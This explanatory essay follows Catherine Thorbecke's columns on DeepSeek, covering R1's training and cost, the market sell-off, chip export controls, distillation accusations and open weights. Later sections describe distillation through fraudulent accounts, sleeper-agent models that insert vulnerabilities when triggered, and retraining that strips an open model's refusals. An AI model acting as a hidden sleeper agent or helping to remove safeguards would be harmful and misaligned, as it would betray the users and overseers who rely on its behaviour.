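# Catherine Thorbecke on DeepSeek and the rise of Chinese AI labs

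## DeepSeek's R1, the $5.6 million figure and the sell-off of January 2025

Catherine Thorbecke writes a column on Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion. She came from CNN in June 2024 and had earlier worked at ABC News for more than six years, according to Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg Opinion hires Thorbecke to cover Asia tech*.

Thorbecke's columns repeatedly discuss DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and cost far less to use. A week later, investors sold US technology shares, which lost about $1 trillion in value. Press reports said R1 had cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek had published a similar figure, but it was for a different model and covered only part of the expense. Thorbecke's interpretation of the episode depends on how much can be concluded from that figure.

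### DeepSeek before R1

Liang Wenfeng set up the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 and founded DeepSeek in 2023, according to Global Neighbours' *China’s DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up*. The fund gave the start-up an unusual asset because High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, processors used to train AI models, according to the technology news site KrASIA. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that Liang hired new graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities and let them choose much of their own work.

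DeepSeek set off price cuts in China eight months before the sell-off on Wall Street. On 6 May 2024 it released V2, a model with 236 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained network), which ranked among the top Chinese models on performance and price. The country's largest technology companies responded by cutting their own prices. KrASIA reported that Baidu made two of its models free four hours after Alibaba Cloud announced its cuts. Fortune (2024) described the big companies as almost giving access away.

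Thorbecke wrote a column about DeepSeek in June 2024, the month Bloomberg announced her hiring. The following January, her colleague Olson (2025) cited the column in *China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley* as a sign that the company's growing capabilities had been public for months.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, an earlier model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a network of 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the network into many small sub-networks, the experts. For each token, a router scores each expert's fit, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. The computation per token therefore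 depends on the 37 billion active parameters rather than the full 671 billion.

In this design, the router can overload a few experts and leave the rest idle, which is a known weakness. To correct this, DeepSeek added a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek also did part of the arithmetic in eight-bit numbers, which take up less memory, and scheduled the work so that the chips kept computing while data moved between them.

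R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but not yet trained as a chatbot. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the main training problems were ones whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with test cases.

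For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. If attempt *i* earned the reward *r*, its "advantage" was

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the sixteen attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Scoring attempts against each other also saves money, because the older standard method requires training a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going.

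DeepSeek first ran this procedure without showing the model any human examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps. But its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added training on about 800,000 worked examples and another round of reinforcement learning.

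R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and was further behind on factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. On this evidence, R1 had roughly caught up with o1 in mathematics and programming but had not overtaken it.

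DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Thorbecke usually calls such models "open source", though strictly an open-source model would also include its training data and code.

### What the $5.576 million pays for

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 GPUs had run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It did not rent any chips at that rate. Pre-training, the long first stage on raw text, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That is a little under two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Two short stages followed, one to let the model handle longer documents and one to tune it as an assistant. DeepSeek later published the same kind of calculation for R1.

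| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: longer context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3: total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
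| **R1: total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training cost to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The paper's dollar estimate is lower than DeepSeek's, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. This calculation can't verify DeepSeek's records, but it shows that the reported hours fit the reported model and that V3 did not have to depart from the known relation between size, data and computing.

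The $5.6 million figure leaves out several costs, some of which DeepSeek disclosed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes the cost of earlier research and of trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, which would include failed runs. Because the figure counts only GPU-hours, priced at an hourly rental rate, it also omits salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning in post-training by having it learn from the outputs of an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training can hardly include the development of that model.

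A revised version of the R1 paper, published in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, gave R1's own cost as $294,000. This was the first estimate DeepSeek had released, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The figure covers three jobs on 512 H800s. It excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s and the cost of V3, the base model on which R1 was built. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* therefore added the $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for V3.

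The two sums total about $5.9 million. The "$6 million" that Olson and others attached to R1 in January 2025 was therefore nearly right as the cost of the final training runs, though partly by luck, because only V3's figure had been published by then.

The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that other estimates for V3 are much higher, from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. At $2 an hour, a final training run costing $300 million would have used more than fifty times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported, which is almost impossible given V3's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The higher estimates make sense only if they also include the chips, staff and research, and DeepSeek has not published a total for those.

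### From the release to the sell-off

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025 "with little fanfare" (Sun and Zhang, 2025, *DeepSeek’s success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies*). By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Semafor (2025) reported that by the morning of 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT to lead the iPhone download charts in the United States and China.

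Nvidia fell 17% that Monday, losing $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to Project Syndicate (2025). Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* put the total loss for US technology stocks at $1 trillion, and energy shares fell too. Technology companies had committed enormous sums to data centres on the assumption that better AI needs ever more chips and electricity. To the investors who sold, much of that spending looked like waste if a small Chinese firm could do without the extra chips and power. The economist Amar Bhide (2025) argued that DeepSeek's methods could reduce demand for data centres if its claims proved true.

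The sell-off came a week after R1's launch, and there are several possible explanations for the delay, all compatible with one another. The launch was quiet and fell on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, a public holiday when US markets were closed. For the next few days R1 mostly interested specialists, who could read the paper and test the model. Everyone else, including investors, noticed when the app reached the top of the charts. The cost figure had been public since December, in the V3 paper, without causing comparable alarm. It seems to have frightened people only once they could set it beside a model that matched o1. Olson blamed blind spots on Wall Street and in the technology industry, while Thorbecke blamed an insular American belief that only Silicon Valley can lead.

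Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. The recovery suggests that the sellers were too quick to infer from a cheap training run that demand for chips would fall, though it doesn't show that they had misread DeepSeek's costs. Olson had warned against the same inference on 28 January, arguing that future winners would need both raw computing power and the efficiency that Chinese firms had learned.

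### Did DeepSeek prove it?

In a column written that same week and republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025) on 31 January, Thorbecke said DeepSeek had "proved AI breakthroughs could happen at a fraction of the cost", despite US export controls on advanced chips. Other commentators were more careful. Sun and Zhang wrote that the model "reportedly" cost a fraction of its rival's price, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025) spoke of an "apparent achievement" whose details were not yet known. Their caution was more justified in January 2025, because the only evidence on cost was DeepSeek's own account of V3. The journal publication and the scaling calculation later supported Thorbecke's claim, at least for the final training runs.

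More seriously, she doesn't say what DeepSeek's cost is a fraction of, since she gives no sum and names no rival model. American labs seldom publish training costs, so their side of the comparison is guesswork. Scientific American reports that rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's $5.9 million is nearly a third of $20 million but about a fifteenth of $90 million. Both fit her description, though the smaller fraction would justify more panic.

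Some popular comparisons are misleading because they mix different kinds of spending. As late as October 2026, the Global Times' *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026) compared the cost of a training run, roughly $6 million, with the "hundreds of millions of dollars in investment" behind OpenAI's models, which funded a whole enterprise. Other comparisons use models from different periods. The Diplomat's *China’s AI Shock?* (2025) measured V3 against GPT-4 and Claude 3, but GPT-4 was already 21 months old when V3 appeared. Training methods improve every year, so any developer should be able to match an older model for less money, and DeepSeek can't take credit for the whole gap.

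The word "breakthroughs" also needs care. A Chinese software entrepreneur quoted by Global Neighbours said that followers can replicate 90% of a pioneer's results at 1% of the cost. The percentages aren't literal, but the point applies to R1 because OpenAI had already shown that a model could improve by reasoning at length. If DeepSeek had also trained on OpenAI's outputs, as Microsoft was then investigating, OpenAI would have borne even more of the cost. But OpenAI had kept its method secret, so DeepSeek had to find one that worked. By publishing it, DeepSeek showed other labs that reinforcement learning on checkable problems can produce strong reasoning without human examples to copy. That deserves to be called a breakthrough, though its full cost includes the experiments left out of the $294,000 figure.

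The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, writing on interest.co.nz, said DeepSeek had proved that clever software can make up for weaker hardware "at least partly". The training figures support this more modest claim, but they don't show that anyone with $6 million could have built R1, which also required the staff, the chips and the earlier models.

Thorbecke's phrase is much easier to defend if "cost" means what customers pay. According to Olson, DeepSeek charged businesses 55 cents per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15. Stanford FSI put the overall saving compared with o1 at 90%. A company can sell below cost for a while, but R1's weights were public, so any firm with enough GPUs could run the model and measure the cost itself.

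## Why the West was surprised: Thorbecke's argument and its critics

In her column "Chinese Tech Keeps Surprising the West", which Advisor Perspectives republished, Thorbecke blamed the shock of January 2025 on powerful Americans who had failed to notice the impressive models DeepSeek had been releasing for a year. She attributed this failure partly to prejudice and partly to the difficulty of following Chinese technology from abroad. She also claimed that US export controls had pushed Chinese engineers to invent and that talk of copying was a diversion, two claims that later events have tested more severely.

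### What Americans missed

Thorbecke argues that US technology leaders present themselves as visionaries, and that investors reward them whether or not their predictions come true. She attributes this to an insular belief that nobody else can lead, which she ties to xenophobia. She also lists practical obstacles, including the language barrier Americans face, the two countries' separate social media, and the decline in foreign reporters working in China. Chinese founders have also had reason to avoid publicity since their government cracked down on the power of technology companies. She notes that American executives had prime seats at Donald Trump's inauguration, while the world knew very little about DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

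Six months before R1 became famous, few people in the West "aside from obsessive AI professionals" had heard of DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Those professionals could read a long interview with Liang that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, translated in November 2024, as its article *DeepSeek V4* mentions. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 should have made people take notice in December, and that his own company certainly had. He was writing after the event, but his account suggests that DeepSeek surprised investors and the general press more than it surprised rival labs.

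The charge of xenophobia is harder to establish. Thorbecke offers no evidence that the cause was prejudice rather than inattention, and a small, unknown start-up in Toulouse might have gone unnoticed too. Amodei's essay lends her some unintended support. He thought V3's low cost was roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected, and that the novelty was that a Chinese company had got there first. If he is right, the company's nationality accounts for much of the alarm, though many investors probably didn't know about the cost trend.

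Her complaint about the press has better support. She argued that coverage of Chinese technology focuses on Xi Jinping and geopolitical rivalry and therefore misses the people doing the work. CJR, a magazine about journalism, also found that much of the DeepSeek coverage treated the story as a contest between countries. The investor Marc Andreessen did the same when he called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment".

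Thorbecke wanted the engineers to get more attention, saying they often innovate "despite their government, not because of it". DeepSeek fit this argument because it grew out of a hedge fund and had a young staff. She added that nearly half of the world's top AI talent comes from China. That figure is based on where people come from, so it includes some who work for American labs. She also said that Chinese technology workers work longer hours than their foreign counterparts, sometimes on the "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

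### Did scarcity make DeepSeek inventive?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Thorbecke argued that the policy forced DeepSeek's engineers to do more with less and made the Chinese authorities work harder to manufacture chips at home, consequences that US policymakers hadn't always foreseen.

Others made the same case that week. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers there were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. Stanford FSI also reports that DeepSeek's Liang decided to concentrate on new model structures because China had limited access to advanced chips.

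Bloomberg's editorial board disagreed with that reading of the policy. Its editorial, *DeepSeek's AI Triumph Shouldn't Deep-Six Chip Curbs* (Bloomberg Law, 30 January 2025), called the models a genuine accomplishment but no argument for lifting the restrictions. The disagreement is limited, because Thorbecke's column describes side effects of the controls and doesn't ask the government to lift them. Someone can believe that a shortage of chips made DeepSeek more inventive and still support the controls.

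Amodei disputed the causal claim, arguing that export controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. He cited reports that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that a major American lab had two to three times as many. He argued that DeepSeek was therefore not much more constrained than its American rivals.

He also thought V3 was less unusual than it seemed. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of the previous year, which he counted as another factor of two, so it could have cost an eighth as much as they did without beating the trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a little under a fifth of it.

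Amodei had a commercial interest in restraining a competitor, and he conceded that nobody could be certain of the 50,000 chips. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in the controls: Nvidia could at first sell China chips that matched American ones in performance, smugglers brought in others, and slow updates to the rules gave companies time to stockpile. On this view, R1 is little guide to the effects of a real chip shortage, because chips were not yet truly scarce in 2024.

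Amodei's most important point is that labs use efficiency gains to train better models for the same money, rather than to buy fewer chips. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American lab can apply them to a much larger cluster than DeepSeek has access to. A shortage of chips can therefore lead Chinese labs to real inventions and still leave them behind.

### The long wait for V4

By early 2026 DeepSeek's next major model was noticeably late. Thorbecke (2026) opened her 4 March column, *Silicon Valley’s Uproar Elevates DeepSeek*, by asking where it was. There had been false rumours of a Lunar New Year release, and the industry had been in suspense since. She called the public feud between OpenAI and Anthropic over a Pentagon contract and safety concerns "a welcome distraction" in the meantime.

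DeepSeek released V4 in late April, fifteen months after R1. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translated, attributed the delay partly to disagreements inside the company and partly to chips. DeepSeek had tried to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend line, and in mid-2025 it had a serious training failure. It also put off training a model to generate images and other media, mainly because it was short of computing power and cash.

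DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. Huawei's chips matter for inference, the work of running a finished model for users. A Chinese technology blogger who read the V4 report found that DeepSeek had written much of the low-level code in TileLang, a language whose code programmers can translate for different makers' chips, instead of relying entirely on Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek had also adopted an open number format that suits several Chinese processors.

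These changes fit Thorbecke's prediction about homegrown chips, but they also show how much that effort can harm a lab. ChinaTalk's writers think DeepSeek was expected, more than any other lab, to prove that Chinese chips were good enough. They believe it lost money and staff as a result, and that this expectation probably caused the failed training run. Other labs relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia computing abroad. Thorbecke had presented homegrown chips and inventive engineering as two effects of the controls, but in DeepSeek's case the push for domestic chips seems to have slowed the engineers, which fits her phrase "despite their government."

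DeepSeek itself acknowledged the shortage in a footnote to its V4 announcement. It said that a lack of high-end computing limited how many requests the larger version, V4 Pro, could handle, and that the price should drop once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the processors in 2026, which ChinaTalk compares with a single week of American chip production, adjusted for quality.

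Chris McGuire was one of three fellows who assessed the model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. He took V4 as evidence that export controls work and have left DeepSeek with a damaging shortage of chips. He noted that US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and that DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 paper. Though he firmly supports the controls, he also credited V4 with real engineering achievements, above all a design that handles very long documents with a fraction of the computing V3 needed.

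### The November 2026 rule

The US has loosened its chip controls as well as tightened them. At the end of 2025 Trump moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were about 18 months behind the best, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A year later the government turned its attention to Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules had not blocked. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, said its new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing limits.

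The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same score. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

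Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, rents much of its computing overseas. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the same Reuters reporting, adds that Moonshot is looking for computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but that a person familiar with its operations doubts domestic capacity can make up the shortfall.

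This forecast is conditional and was made only a week after the rule began, but it still counts against the view that restrictions mainly help Chinese labs. Thorbecke's argument also has new evidence. That same week, another Chinese lab, Z.AI, released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models about three or more times as large.

### The copying charge

Thorbecke called it an entrenched bias to believe that China only copies. She pointed out that Silicon Valley has copied too, since TikTok's success forced American companies to imitate it. When TikTok users fled to Red Note, another Chinese app, in January 2025, she found that Red Note's recommendations and search made Facebook and Instagram look years behind.

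Liang took a less flattering view of Chinese business. In an interview translated by ChinaTalk, he said that Chinese companies had long left invention to others while they made money from applications, and that China should become a contributor "instead of freeriding". DeepSeek was his attempt to change that. Amodei, who was no supporter of DeepSeek, acknowledged that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations".

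DeepSeek was accused specifically of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs without permission. Just Security reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its model's hidden reasoning, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's web data might have contained some AI-written text.

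Thorbecke dismissed Microsoft's suspicions about DeepSeek as a diversion and found them ironic, since OpenAI had trained its own models on writing and art taken from the internet. That is a fair point, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what Microsoft suspected.

A much more detailed accusation followed on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and similar clues, but its post describes this evidence without reproducing it.

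DeepSeek therefore accounted for about 1% of the 16 million exchanges, though Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed all of them to DeepSeek.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated how much the exchanges could help the labs' models. He thought DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The other two labs might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model; a comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor, because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts.

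Chinese academics responded by alleging double standards. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained models on GPT outputs, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The article also cites Cursor, an American coding tool whose developers built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That comparison is weak, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic was complaining about false accounts and broken terms of service.

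Reports from November 2026 suggest that distillation may matter more than Lambert thought. An unnamed source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. According to Faisal's summary, Moonshot has switched to learning from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use.

Lambert's explanation for the practice also complicates Thorbecke's account of the controls. A lab that can't buy enough chips can make up for some of the missing computing power by using another company's model to produce training data. The scarcity that may have taught Chinese engineers to do more with less therefore also gave them a stronger reason to distil.

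## Open weights: why she opposed a ban and whether the openness will last

In February 2025 Thorbecke argued that R1's open weights would make a US ban largely ineffective. By April 2026 she was asking whether Chinese labs could afford to keep giving their models away, and six months later she asked whether Beijing would let them.

### The case against a ban

In her February column, which The Edge Singapore carried, Thorbecke suspected it was only a matter of time before DeepSeek faced a sweeping crackdown from Washington. TikTok was operating under a temporary reprieve from a US ban, and the US had recently designated Tencent, the Chinese games publisher, an alleged military company. DeepSeek stored its data on Chinese servers, so lawmakers would worry that Beijing could collect Americans' data or influence them through the model's answers.

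She also granted that the US could fairly block Chinese software, since China blocks Google's search engine and Meta's social networks. She still thought it was a bad idea, because Americans would benefit from cheaper AI and Chinese competition would weaken the US technology giants whose dominance worries both Democrats and Republicans. But she didn't expect the two countries' consumer technology to coexist in that political climate.

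Her main, more practical argument was that banning the app would not take the model away from programmers, because DeepSeek had already published its weights and a paper explaining most of its methods. Programmers could keep modifying the model and building products on it, as could everyone outside the US. She concluded that American companies should learn from DeepSeek's methods and that the US should fully embrace open models.

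How well a ban works depends on what it covers. DeepSeek's app sends whatever a user types to the company's servers, and a government can press Apple and Google to remove it from their stores. DeepSeek also sells a hosted service, which lets other companies' software send requests to its servers, and a government can forbid domestic firms from buying it. The weights are files that people around the world have already copied, and no order to DeepSeek can delete those copies.

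Thorbecke is right about the files, but a government could still make them hard to use commercially. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each, so loading the model requires at least nine Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Many businesses would rent those chips from a cloud company, so a rule barring American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models could end much of the models' business use in the US without affecting hobbyists or foreign users. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* proposed a narrower restriction, keeping Chinese open models out of critical American systems.

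Thorbecke's argument is strong against a ban meant to stop American companies from relying on Chinese models, because blocking the app does very little to prevent that. It is weak against a ban meant to keep Americans' data out of China. Blocking the app and the hosted service is enough for that, because someone who runs R1 on an American server sends DeepSeek nothing.

### What governments did

Most of the restrictions were narrow. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, several US federal agencies and state governments barred employees from using DeepSeek on official devices. Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan adopted similar policies. Germany went further and asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, alleging that it illegally transferred personal data to China.

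The sweeping US crackdown had not come by October 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The US had instead responded with bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and efforts to strengthen American open models.

Washington later agreed with part of Thorbecke's advice. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that called for leading American open models, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, the following month.

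### How much the weights reveal

Thorbecke said openness gave "a tremendous amount of transparency" and might ease fears of Beijing's control. Open weights let outsiders run the model privately, test it as often as they like and change it. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its owner alters it, whereas a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. DeepSeek also withheld details of its training data, as Thorbecke acknowledged, so outsiders can't check what the model learned from or repeat the training.

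Access to the weights lets users avoid some of DeepSeek's censorship. Chinese law requires AI services to "uphold core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app refuses many questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Much of this filtering happens in the app and on the website, so running the model locally avoids it, but some of it is in the weights. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a modified version that it said was free of political censorship and pro-Beijing bias.

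R1's evasive or propagandistic answers are a bigger problem than its outright refusals, because a user will notice a refusal but may mistake such an answer for a neutral one. ChinaFile describes a test in which three researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 questions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive. Fewer than 2% got no answer, but over 11% of the answers did not match the model's reasoning or the question. The test also gives Thorbecke some support, since the researchers could compare R1's answers with its reasoning only because DeepSeek lets users see that reasoning.

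Many business customers don't care about the censorship. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that companies use the models to answer questions such as where a customer's order is, which rarely involve Taiwan. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, thinks this is short-sighted because political censorship also changes the material a model learns from, so misinformation can spread into other subjects. Counting how often a model refuses to answer doesn't show whether this has happened.

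Deliberately hidden behaviour would be even harder to find. Just Security cites Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular context triggers different behaviour. Such a model could write secure code for most users but insert vulnerabilities for a chosen organisation. Ordinary safety tests often miss the behaviour, and attempts to train it away can teach the model to hide it better. Just Security presents this as a risk and gives no example of it in a DeepSeek model. Closed models carry the same risk, and outsiders have even fewer ways to examine them. Open weights therefore justify trusting DeepSeek's models more than an equally secretive company's closed ones, but they don't justify using them in a power grid.

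### Does openness create dependence?

Some critics object to the models' popularity more than to their contents. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) argues that Beijing is repeating an old industrial strategy of stealing intellectual property, subsidising domestic producers, shutting out foreign ones and then flooding the world market. On this account, free Chinese models threaten the roughly $700 billion that American companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year, because that investment has to earn enough to pay for the next advance. In *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, Raleigh (2026) warns of global dependency and Chinese leverage over the West.

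A supplier can cut off imported gas or a hosted service, but not an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded. If the Chinese labs stopped publishing new versions, however, the model would gradually fall behind, and the company would have to switch to another supplier or pay for further development itself. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) noted that Beijing's support for open models had been substantial but might not continue.

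### Can the labs afford to give models away?

Thorbecke discussed the labs' finances in her column of 16 April 2026, *Why China Can’t Quit ‘Open’ AI*. Earlier that month Alibaba had released its third proprietary model, which customers can use but not download. This alarmed developers because Alibaba's Qwen models are the world's most popular open models. In the version the Taipei Times printed, she wrote that openness brings a lab prestige and global attention but "does not pay for the enormous cost of training and running AI".

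Open weights are hard to profit from because the licence lets others copy them. A lab that publishes its weights can still charge for a hosted service, but any cloud company can download them and sell the same service with no training costs to recover. A closed model lets the lab set its own price, which competition at home and the demands of new shareholders made more attractive in 2026.

Against this Thorbecke set the benefits of wide use. Developers abroad test and adapt the models, labs learn from one another's work, and the technology spreads through the Chinese economy. Openness also helps to train the engineers China needs, and it now has the government's approval. She cited several figures to show how far the models had spread:

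- Qwen accounted for more than half of worldwide downloads of open models. That is a share of downloads, which says little about how much people use the models, and it leaves out closed models such as ChatGPT altogether.
- A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that about 80% of the companies pitching to it that use open models use Chinese ones. Start-ups that use only closed models are not in the calculation. If a quarter of the companies pitching used open models, the estimate would mean that 20% of all of them used Chinese ones.
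- The coding start-up Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion, confirmed in March 2026 that its Composer 2 model came partly from Kimi K2.5.

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reported that by mid-2025 developers had published more than 113,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen, against 27,000 based on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek's models. Alibaba's change of course mattered because, by this measure, developers built far more on its models than on DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek had made Chinese open models famous. Lawfare reports that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, so its customers are probably more sensitive to price than large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

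Thorbecke predicted that Chinese labs would mix open and closed releases but would not abandon openness. She noted that the industry had never been uniform, since ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had always kept its models closed. That is true of ByteDance's main products, but the company has published several smaller models on Hugging Face, including one for writing code. Baidu moved in the opposite direction from Alibaba, opening its Ernie 4.5 models after years of preferring closed ones. Both examples fit her prediction of a mixture better than they fit a general retreat from openness.

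### Her answer on misuse

Thorbecke took seriously the fear that open models could help criminals and hostile states. That fear had grown after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. She answered that attackers would still need immense computing power to use the largest models, and that openness lets more people find flaws. She said the alternative was to trust large companies that claim to know best.

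Her point about computing power is weak, because running one copy of a large model is much cheaper than training it. Sixteen rented chips would be enough for a model of R1's size, and they would cost $32 an hour at the rate of $2 per chip that DeepSeek used in its own accounts. An attacker who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need far more chips, so computing power limits the scale of an attack but doesn't prevent one.

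Openness also makes safeguards easier to remove. Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek had taught it to avoid, and someone else could use similar methods to remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack. The developer can't then withdraw the model or block the user's account.

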